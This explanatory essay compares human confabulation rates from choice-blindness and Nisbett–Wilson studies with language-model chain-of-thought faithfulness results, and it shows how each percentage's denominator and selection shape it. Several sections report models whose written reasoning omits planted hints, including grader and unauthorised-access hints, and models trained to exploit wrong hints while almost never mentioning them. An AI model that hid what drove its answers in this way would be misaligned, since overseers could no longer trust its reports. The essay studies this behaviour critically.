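# Why published confabulation rates for people and language models cannot be compared directly, and how to compare them

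## What studies of human and model confabulation measure

Confabulation is a false but seemingly sincere account of what caused one's own answer or choice. Psychologists have documented it in healthy people since the 1970s. More recently, AI researchers have looked for something similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will explain their own answers when asked. Both groups of researchers report their results as percentages, but these percentages cannot be compared directly.

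In a well-known study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and on some trials covertly handed them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at the time on 13% of those trials. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time.

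People miss 87% of swaps and the model leaves out 75% of hints, but these percentages count different events under different rules, so they cannot show whether models are about as bad as people or worse. Either view might turn out to be right. Some readers will conclude that the two are about equally bad. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, draw a similar parallel between a model's misleading reasoning and the rationalisations of human shoppers, although they add that they do not claim models think like people. Others conclude that models are worse. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer by the computer scientist Alona Fyshe for the Canadian AI institute Amii, argues that the words of a person thinking aloud usually match the person's thoughts and that there is no such assurance for a model's words.

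### Confabulation about reasons

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti distinguishes confabulation from lying by what the speaker believes. In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), she says people confabulate when they tell a story that they believe but that the relevant evidence does not support. Someone who knows the story is untrue is lying.

Her best illustration uses three imaginary shoppers in a set-up from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 stockings study. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and explains the choice by saying that this pair was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that reason. Her belief is false, but her account of her choice is true, so she has not confabulated. Roberto picked the pair because of its position, but he does not know this and gives brightness as the cause, so he has confabulated. Position swayed Swati too, but she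 takes "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify the choice. She gives a respectable reason for buying stockings and is not trying to report a cause.

Roberto, Sylvia and Swati all say the same thing. Nobody could tell them apart from a transcript, because they differ in what motivated them and how they understood the question. Bortolotti thinks real participants are most plausibly like Roberto, but she does not rule out that some are like Sylvia or Swati.

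She also prefers to define confabulation as an *ill-grounded* explanation instead of a false one, because a person with no access to the real cause might still name it by luck. This definition seems philosophically right, but it is hard to use for scoring. Experimenters can often check whether an account matches the cause, but can much less often check how the speaker arrived at it, so the experiments mostly count false accounts and score lucky guesses as accurate.

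For language models, "sincere-seeming" describes only how the text reads. The word "confabulation" implies nothing about whether a model is sincere or experiences anything. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the uses of confabulated text, lists this as one reason some writers prefer the term to "hallucination", which suggests that the system perceives things.

### Two other uses of the word

In the clinic, confabulation is a symptom of damaged memory. One cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. When asked how he could have four children in that time, he says, also falsely, that they are adopted. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines the symptom as producing false memories without intending to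 deceive. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that falsehood is not essential, because the patient's apparent memory lacks the right causal link to the past and could still be true by accident.

Henry is wrong about what happened to him, whereas Roberto remembers what he picked but is wrong about why he picked it. Rates from memory clinics measure errors like Henry's, so they don't belong in a comparison of how well people and models explain their choices.

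The other use causes more trouble because it appears in the AI literature, where "confabulation" often means a confident factual error. The US standards agency NIST uses it this way in its guidance on generative AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), and *Confabulation* notes that researchers commonly treat it as interchangeable with "hallucination". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for fabrication that fills in for a fact the model lacks. *The Character of Confabulation* applies a typology from Korsakoff and Alzheimer's patients to a small model's answers to trivia questions and reports the share of questions on which the model confabulates. Someone searching for a model's "confabulation rate" could easily find that number, but it concerns false statements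 about the world. Comparing it with the result of the face study would mean comparing wrong trivia answers with unnoticed card swaps.

Factual errors and false self-explanations can occur separately. A model might answer a question correctly but misreport how it reached the answer. It might also wrongly answer C because a note in the question pointed to C, and accurately report that the note was the reason.

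### Chain of thought and faithfulness

Most of the evidence about models concerns the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13, adds up the sides and answers 30. In 2022 researchers found that prompting models to write such steps improved their answers. Since 2024, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write them without prompting. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold their reasoning models' raw chains of thought from the public, which limits what outsiders can test.

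A chain of thought may not record how the model reached its answer, even though it looks as if it does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that developers judge the chain by whether the answer is correct, and a model can get the answer right without following the steps it wrote.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning describes what actually produced its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that faithfulness differs from plausibility, because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that mattered. Researchers roughly agree on this but make the idea precise in different ways.

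Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, offer one of the more exact versions. They break a question x into concepts, such as the age and the gender of two job applicants. For each concept C they measure a causal effect, meaning how far the model's answers shift when that concept alone changes:

CE(x, C) = average over alternative values c′ of D_KL( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

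Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers then estimate how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness on that question is the correlation between the two sets of scores across concepts. It is high when the explanations most often cite the concepts that change the answers most. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is not a share of false explanations, so it cannot be compared directly with 13% or 25% either.

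Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the written steps to be logically sound as well as causally relevant and complete. A model that openly reported a bad reason for its answer would fail that standard but pass most tests of whether the real influence appears in the text.

The studies also differ in timing. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, while the people in the face study gave their reasons after choosing. Some model studies ask for an explanation after the answer, which is closer to the human case. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes that later explanation as a separate computation that starts from the written answer and may not involve whatever produced that answer.

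### Why the experimenter has to know the cause

To call an explanation false, an experimenter has to know the real cause from some source other than the explanation. Researchers call this independent knowledge *ground truth*, and it is seldom available in everyday life. If a friend says she took a job because she liked the team, she may be right, or the short commute may have decided it, and we have no other record to check. The same problem arises with models. Matton and colleagues concede that faithfulness has no ground truth in general, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) starts by observing that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from confabulation.

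Researchers usually address this problem with a *planted cause*, an influence that the experimenter adds or controls and whose effect on the answer can therefore be measured without asking the person or model about it. In a simple case described by Matton and colleagues, the experimenter asks a model which of two applicants is better qualified for a nursing job, then asks again with only the applicants' genders swapped. If the model's preference follows gender but its explanations cite only age and skills, the explanations have left out a cause. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* plants the cause in the model's internal activity, by inserting a pattern that represents a known concept, and checks whether the model's reports about itself reflect it.

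Two procedures supply most of the ground truth behind the popular comparison.

In the swapped-choice procedure, a person picks one of two options and the experimenter records the pick. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to present the other option as the one the person chose, and asks for the reasons. Failure to notice the switch is called *choice blindness*, and people who don't notice often give reasons for the option they did not choose. Wu (2026) later adapted the procedure to written text in *Aligning to Illusions* and tested it on both people and language models. Šekrst and Geld explain that the procedure works as a test because the record of the original decision does not depend on anything the participant says later.

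That record shows what a participant chose but not why. If she chose the blonde woman and says she liked the dark hair, her explanation cannot be right, but "nice smile" might be true of either face. The swap happens after the choice and can influence only the explanation, so it is not a planted cause in the strict sense. A participant who accepts the wrong face is also mistaken about both what she chose and why, which makes her case a little closer to Henry's than Roberto's was.

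The hint test goes as follows:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again with a cue that points to a particular option, for instance a remark that a Stanford professor favours A.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student's written reasoning mentions the note. The ground truth is the cause of the new answer, which the experimenters take to be the cue because they changed nothing else. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning that doesn't mention the cue as the standard example of unfaithful reasoning, in which information gets from the question to the answer without passing through the written steps.

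The hint test also checks only the influence that the experimenters added, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness about injected hints from faithfulness in general. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, when an explanation doesn't mention the hint, the transcript can't show whether the model's computation used the hint or never engaged with it.

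In the swapped-choice procedure, a clear-cut false account is something the participant says, such as praise for hair the chosen woman did not have, while in the hint test it is something the model's text leaves out. These are different kinds of failure, and there is no obvious way to convert a rate of one into a rate of the other.

### Selection effects

A *selection effect* is a distortion in a figure caused by how cases got into the count. Suppose one railway surveys the people queuing at its refund desk and finds that 90% of them had a late train, while another surveys everyone on the platform and finds 20%. Even if both surveys are accurate, they are almost no help in judging which railway runs later, because late trains bring people to a refund desk.

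Published confabulation rates have a good deal of the refund desk about them. I don't think this is a fault in the original experiments.

Johansson and colleagues wanted to show that ordinary people can produce confabulated reports, and Anthropic describes its own scenarios as somewhat contrived. Researchers who ask whether something can happen are free to pick conditions that favour it. The resulting percentages don't estimate how often it happens, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how much more often one group confabulates.

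Selection can enter a published rate at five points, and a reader can check them in this order:

1. Counting: researchers decide which event the percentage records (a missed swap, a false reason, an unmentioned hint) and which cases it is a percentage of.
2. Tasks: they tend to choose tasks on which they expect an influence to go unreported.
3. Trials: they keep or drop trials, questions and participants according to how those turned out, as the hint test does when it keeps only the answers that moved.
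4. Scoring: their method catches some false explanations and misses others, so part of any difference between two rates may lie in how easily each study could recognise an error.
5. Publication: authors and journals may favour striking failures over dull successes, which then never reach the reader.

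## Working out what each percentage counts

You can find out what a percentage counts by turning it back into a fraction. The numerator is the number of events the researchers recorded, and the denominator is the number of cases in which they looked for one. It also helps to write down whether a case is a person, a single choice or one run of a model, because the same experiment can give quite different percentages for each.

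### The swapped faces

Johansson and colleagues recruited 120 people and excluded two who saw how the card trick worked because the experimenter made a mistake performing it. The other 118 each chose one face from each of 15 pairs. The experimenter swapped the chosen face in the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs for every participant, which makes 118 × 3 = 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these at the time, and 46/354 is the 13%.

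That figure pools six groups, who saw either similar or dissimilar faces for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but even those shown dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of them immediately.

The researchers counted any sign that a participant had noticed something wrong, even if the participant didn't say that the faces had changed. Afterwards they asked everyone increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed something could pick out the pictures they had suspected. A correct pick counted as a later detection, with a separate category for people who also picked pictures that weren't part of the trick. With all of these detections included, the rate was at most 26%.

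Participants missed 87% of swaps or about 74%, depending on how long the researchers kept asking. The interview's opening question, about whether anything seemed odd, added one detection.

All of these are rates per swap. A rate per person can be very different. In one of the team's earlier experiments, 22 people chose between faces on a computer screen, with five swaps each. They detected 32% of the swaps and missed 68%, but only 9 of the 22 people (41%) missed all five. A report could accurately say either that people miss about two swaps in three or that most people notice at least one. The per-person figure also depends on how many swaps each person faces, since five swaps give more chances to notice one than three do. People who have noticed one swap also start looking for others. When the researchers discarded every trial after a person's first detection, the detection rate per swap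 fell from 32% to 20%.

The same document contains another figure of about 87%, which is the share of participants in the computer experiments who said they would have noticed if someone had switched their choices. It measures what people predicted about themselves, not how many swaps they missed.

### Missed swaps and false reasons

None of these figures is a confabulation rate. To measure confabulation, the researchers asked participants for their reasons and sorted those given on swapped trials into eight categories, running roughly from confabulation to truthful report.

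The reasons range from those that mention a feature found only on the wrong face to those that fit only the face the person had picked. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he or she had chosen her because she smiled. The woman in the original choice had smiled. Johansson and colleagues call such cases unquestionably truthful. That may be a little strong, because the smile need not have decided the choice. But nobody could score the account as false on the evidence available, and a count of missed swaps would include it along with reasons that describe the wrong face.

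Most of the difficulty is in classifying answers between the clear cases. A participant who says "I don't know" has given no account of the choice that could be false. A remark about a nice face could apply to either woman. "I simply love this girl" names no distinguishing feature, but the researchers placed it nearer the confabulation end because such strong feeling is hard to reconcile with having just rejected her. They think the vague reasons are probably confabulations, since people gave them in response to a face they had not chosen. This is plausible, but they infer it from the situation, not from the wording.

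A reader who wants a confabulation rate from this study therefore has to choose between two numerators, neither of which is what the 87% counts. Counting only reasons that mention the wrong face's features gives a minimum, and the researchers required their independent raters to agree unanimously on these. Counting the vague and emotional reasons as well gives a larger number, but it depends on accepting the inference.

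The study is even less informative about ordinary choices. The researchers also collected reasons on three unswapped trials per person, but in those trials participants were holding the face they had chosen. Sorting the reasons by which face they fitted therefore could not separate true reasons from false ones.

### The unmentioned hints

Chen and colleagues' hint test at Anthropic has a different kind of denominator. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions written by experts. The researchers used six types of hint, which *Lie to Me* later reused with its own wording:

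- an expert's opinion, such as the Stanford professor's
- a claim that the model had already chosen this answer in an earlier conversation
- a visual pattern in how the options appear
- metadata containing an answer key
- information about what the automatic grader will accept
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% is the share of answers influenced by a hint in which the model's reasoning mentions that hint. The figure for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 39%. People retelling the result can easily leave out the restriction to influenced answers and say "Claude conceals its reasoning 75% of the time", which nobody measured. The results are from 2025, and both developers have since replaced these models, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

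Anthropic describes the 25% for Claude and the 39% for R1 as averages across hint types. The order reverses on the class of hints that includes unauthorised access, where Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Which model has the higher average therefore depends on the mix of hints.

The percentage also depends on how the researchers take the average. *Lie to Me* gives mention rates for five types of text hint, from 35.5% for the claim about an earlier conversation to 79.4% for unauthorised access. For the same answers, the average is 63.3% if each type has equal weight and 69.7% if every influenced answer has equal weight. The second average is higher because the hints that models mentioned most often also influenced the most answers.

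### Converting between conditional and overall rates

The 25% is a *conditional rate*, a rate among selected trials only. An *overall rate* uses every trial the experimenters ran, including those where the planted cause had no effect. Converting one into the other requires the share of trials on which the cause worked.

In an invented example, an experimenter asks a model 1,000 questions that include a hint, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. The example assumes that the hint caused all 200 switches, although in practice a few would have happened by chance. The model's reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases (25%) and leaves it out in the other 150.

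conditional omission rate = 150 / 200 = 75%

overall omission rate = 150 / 1,000 = 15%

The overall rate is the share of answers moved multiplied by the conditional rate: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The same 150 answers are the numerator of both rates.

Richard Young's *Lie to Me* provides real counts for the same calculation. It tested 12 models with publicly downloadable weights on 498 questions with each of the five text hints, for a total of 498 × 5 × 12 = 29,880 hinted runs. The answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, and a separate model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those. The other 3,115 were omissions, giving a conditional rate of 30.3% and an overall rate of 10.4%.

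The paper's headline total of 41,832 runs is the wrong denominator, because it includes 5,976 runs with no hint and another 5,976 with the sixth type of hint, which rearranged the options and which Young left out of the 10,276. Dividing by the headline total would give a meaningless rate of 7.4%.

The two rates can also rank models differently. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash left the hint out of 60.3% of its influenced answers, compared with 31.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. But hints influenced Qwen's answers on 44.6% of runs and Seed's on only 22.4%. Multiplying the two percentages for each model gives an overall omission rate of about 14% for both, because the overall rate combines how often hints influence a model's answers with how often those answers leave the hint out. These overall rates are approximate because the influence figures include the rearranged options.

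### Why neither rate is a natural frequency

The overall rate leaves nothing out, but the experimenter's choices can change it even when the model explains its answers in the same way. In the invented example, a stronger hint might move 800 answers instead of 200. If the model still mentions the hint in a quarter of those answers, the overall omission rate rises from 15% to 60%. If the experimenter instead keeps the original hint but adds 1,000 questions without hints and divides by all 2,000, the rate falls to 7.5%.

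In another Anthropic experiment, which comes close to the extreme case, researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, and in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Because the hints influenced nearly every answer, the conditional and overall omission rates in those scenarios are almost the same, both 97% or more. The overall rate largely reflects the training to follow hints.

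The remaining 85% includes 800 answers that the hint did not change. The experiment did not test what the model wrote about those answers, so the 85% is not the rate at which the model explained itself accurately.

The conditional rate has the advantage of not varying with how many questions carry hints, but it still depends on which hints the experimenter writes, as the reversal between Claude and R1 shows. Estimating how often a model's explanations omit a real influence in ordinary use would require knowing how common and how strong such influences are there, which neither rate measures.

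The face study has the same limitation. Participants missed 308 swaps at the time, which is 17% of their 1,770 choices (118 × 15), but that percentage depends on the experimenter having swapped three faces in every fifteen. In everyday life, as Johansson and colleagues remark, people very seldom reach for one thing and end up holding another.

### The "hallucination rate"

Another percentage, the hallucination rate, tends to get mixed into these comparisons because of its name. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November report from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, gives hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Readers could easily mistake these for the share of the models' statements that are false.

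Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out the test behind the number. It consists of short factual questions, difficult enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the researchers calculate:

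hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The 59% means that, of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59%. On the rest, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

Since each model's denominator is its own set of failures, a model that knows more can have a higher rate and still make fewer errors. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12 answers in every 100 were wrong. Those 12 come out of 21 that were not correct, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of questions correctly. Its wrong answers were 26% of the other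 84, or about 22 in every 100. Haiku had less than half Fable's hallucination rate and nearly twice as many wrong answers. (The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the pair illustrates the arithmetic and is not a fair contest.)

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article about the firm's tests, gets this denominator wrong. It defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, was accurate on 54% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 88%. If both were shares of the same total, they would add up to 142%. The 88% is actually the share of wrong answers among the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so about 40% of all its answers were wrong. Whenever two outcomes exclude each other and their percentages add up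 to more than 100, at least one of them has a different denominator.

Even a correctly stated hallucination rate counts factual errors and not false self-explanations, so it does not belong beside the other figures.

### The figures as fractions

| Figure | Source | Numerator | Denominator | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Johansson and colleagues | Swaps noticed at the time (46) | All swaps (354) | Swapped trial |
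| At most 26% | Johansson and colleagues | Swaps noticed at the time or later | All swaps (354) | Swapped trial |
| 41% | Johansson and colleagues, earlier experiment | People who noticed none of five swaps (9) | All participants (22) | Person |
| 25% and 39% | Anthropic | Influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint | Answers the hint influenced | Answer, averaged across hint types |
| 75% | Invented example | Moved answers whose reasoning omits the hint (150) | Answers that moved (200) | Moved answer |
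| 15% | Invented example | Moved answers whose reasoning omits the hint (150) | All hinted questions (1,000) | Hinted question |
| 30.3% | *Lie to Me* | Moved answers whose reasoning omits the hint (3,115) | Answers that moved (10,276) | Moved answer |
| 10.4% | *Lie to Me* | Moved answers whose reasoning omits the hint (3,115) | All runs with a text hint (29,880) | Hinted run |
| 59% | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly | Factual question |

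## Checking how the human tasks were chosen

Writing a percentage as a fraction shows what the researchers counted, but not why they chose that task. People explain some choices well and others badly, so a psychologist who studies choices whose causes nobody would think to mention will record many false explanations. The best-known human experiments tend to study choices of this kind, as the psychologists who ran them said in print.

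### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the stockings study from which Bortolotti took her imaginary shoppers. The researchers presented it as a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

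The researchers found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to sway people with the smell of the garments. In a similar survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, people also preferred those on the right.

About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had no effect. Position therefore did not sway everyone who chose that pair, and there is no way to tell which shoppers it did sway. So we cannot infer a confabulation rate of 100% from the fact that nobody mentioned position.

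The problem is easier to see in another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the share of students giving the target answer from 10% to 20% on average. Students almost never cited the word pairs as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of the cued students who gave the target answer would have given it without the cue, and for them such reasons may well have been the true explanation. Nisbett and Wilson concede a similar point, that their participants may often have been right to say some other influence mattered more.

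### How the researchers picked their situations

The stockings and detergent studies belong to a series that Nisbett and Wilson ran to fill gaps in earlier evidence. Most of their criteria were sensible, such as studying everyday mental processes, using little deception, and choosing situations in which people had no strong motive to protect their self-image. But they also say they chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They looked for influences that people would miss, and for irrelevant details that people would believe had affected them.

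They then report that this attempt to bias the studies mostly failed. Most of the details they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected to be irrelevant had an effect, and their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

This weakens any suspicion that Nisbett and Wilson rigged the results, since they could hardly have hand-picked effects they failed to predict. But it doesn't make the situations a fair sample. If the psychologists who designed a situation can't guess what will influence people in it, common sense must be a poor guide there, and according to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, that is when people go wrong. They think people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of how they made it. People will then be right when the real cause is plausible and wrong when it isn't. If that is correct, the error rate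 in a study depends heavily on how many implausible causes the experimenter includes.

Small changes to a task can alter the confabulation rate. In one experiment, students rated a documentary after watching it with a power saw running outside or with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on the ratings. However, 55% of the students who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, while 27% of those who saw the blurred film said the poor focus had done so.

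The clearest example is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson summarise. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, listed superb academic credentials, described her spilling coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of these five facts had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, read one-line descriptions of the facts and guessed what effect each would have.

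| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The same women read the same file, but their accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to nil depending on which judgement they were explaining. Nisbett and Wilson say that the pairings of facts with the other three judgements were chosen "with malice aforethought". Earlier research had found some odd effects, such as people giving higher ratings to someone they expect to meet. If the researchers had asked only about intelligence, they would have reported excellent accuracy.

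The observers' guesses about intelligence were as accurate as the readers' reports (0.98), and Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the readers were also guessing from general knowledge. That conclusion is less secure than the contrast between the judgements. Each correlation covers only five facts, and in a 1978 reply the psychologists Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own mental processes. They also recommended that researchers study when people have such access instead of asking whether they have it.

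### Whether the shoppers were wrong

The shoppers may not have been wrong at all. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credit this objection to Smith and Miller and develop it roughly as follows:

1. Shoppers look at the pairs one at a time, usually from left to right. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed this in their fuller 1978 report of the experiments.
2. At each step, a shopper compares the new pair with the previous one and prefers the new pair if its quality is no worse.
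3. Because the pairs are identical, the new pair is never worse, so the preference moves one place to the right each time.
4. The shopper ends up preferring the last pair, which is the rightmost.
5. What decided the matter was a comparison of quality. Position affected only the order in which the shopper saw the pairs.
6. A shopper who cites quality and denies that position influenced her is therefore describing her decision correctly.

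Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. In their view, the question about position fails one of their four criteria for measuring awareness, because position was not the immediate cause of the choice. The interviewer should have asked whether shoppers had compared the pairs in sequence.

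Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar mechanism themselves, wondering whether people had brought along the shopper's habit of holding off on the first garments they see. They still counted it as an error when people denied that position had affected their choice. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that such readings confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which introspection is supposed to reveal.

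In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, the philosopher Louise Antony asks why none of the shoppers reported following a rule if they were following one. She answers that identical stockings offer no good reason for preferring any pair, so whatever reason a shopper gives will be wrong. She calls these "degraded conditions" and compares the study to testing colour vision in dim light. People might explain their choices badly under such conditions and still be reliable when they do have a reason.

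In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to the commentaries, Shanks and Newell agree that people may not solve problems in the same way under degraded conditions, but they doubt that the shoppers confabulated. They say that part of the rule was in the layout of the table, and that shoppers reported its crucial part, the comparison of quality.

The second point is too generous to the shoppers. The pairs were equally good, so the preference for the newer pair decided every comparison, and the shoppers didn't mention it. A shopper who says her pair is sheerer may really have looked at sheerness, but she is wrong that it distinguished the pairs. Whether she is also wrong about why she chose her pair depends on when she came to believe it was sheerer. If she chose the last pair because she thought it was sheerer, she is like Bortolotti's Sylvia, mistaken about the stockings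 but not about her reason for choosing them. She has confabulated if she chose the pair first and only then decided it was sheerer. We can't tell from the study which of these happened.

The sequential rule is also a conjecture about how the shoppers decided. It predicts that people prefer whatever they see last, but *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people favoured the middle of a row of items such as highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. The rule might explain the choice of stockings, but not position effects in general.

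An older experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, gives firmer evidence that people confabulate. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the swinging cord had helped. Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a cue he had found to be no help. All the people who saw this before the useful hint said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the swinging cord had not. They credited a useless cue, which goes further than failing to mention a real cause.

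### Selective reviews on both sides

Newell and Shanks review several areas of research besides the stockings study and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Some critics say they reached this conclusion by choosing convenient studies.

McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, complain that the review describes no systematic search for studies and that its coverage is partly selective. As an example they give one of their own experiments, in which people learned to choose well in a card-gambling game before they could say what they had learned, though they admit that it had low statistical power. They also mention people who learned to sort green squares by brightness or hue without being told which feature mattered. Those who could name the feature did steadily better as the squares became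 more extreme, while the others showed a different pattern, similar to one found in pigeons.

Another group of commentators accused the review of "cherry picking" studies of whether people make better decisions when distracted. Shanks and Newell reply that the literature was too large to cover in full and that they had discussed the strongest evidence on either side. This isn't a complete answer, because they judged which evidence was strongest, and a reader can't repeat that judgement the way they could repeat a documented search. They do concede that the results with the squares are "impressive evidence for unconscious influences", and they expect researchers to establish such influences in certain conditions.

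The complaint about selection affects the claim that unconscious influences are rare, but not the argument about the stockings, which concerns a single experiment. Adair and Spinner (1981) had made the same complaint about Nisbett and Wilson decades earlier, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, where they called the pair's review of previous research selective and incomplete. We therefore can't use either review to estimate how often people misreport their reasons.

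### A task that was not built to mislead

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used a task with no hidden influence for people to miss. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.

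The researchers worked out what people had really done from the choices themselves. In the standard model, the value of an option is

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is the option's score on an attribute and each w is the weight the person gives to that attribute. The researchers looked for the weights and the combination of shortcuts that best accounted for each person's choices. They then correlated the nine fitted weights with the nine weights the person had reported.

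| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would produce the fully correct method about 17% of the time. People were therefore very good at saying what they had cared about, at least for homes, and much less good at saying how they had combined those considerations. You could report the same participants' results as showing that people know their own priorities well, or that nearly two-thirds of people misdescribe how they choose between homes.

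Morris and colleagues also ran an observer control. New participants each saw all the choices one earlier participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. The original participants had received no such bonus, but their average correlation was still higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Observers could therefore infer a good deal, especially about homes, but the people who had made the choices knew more. The researchers think this extra knowledge probably came from introspection, although they can't rule out that people drew on other knowledge about themselves.

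The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. On average, the scientists expected 36% of participants to report the correct method, which was almost exactly right.

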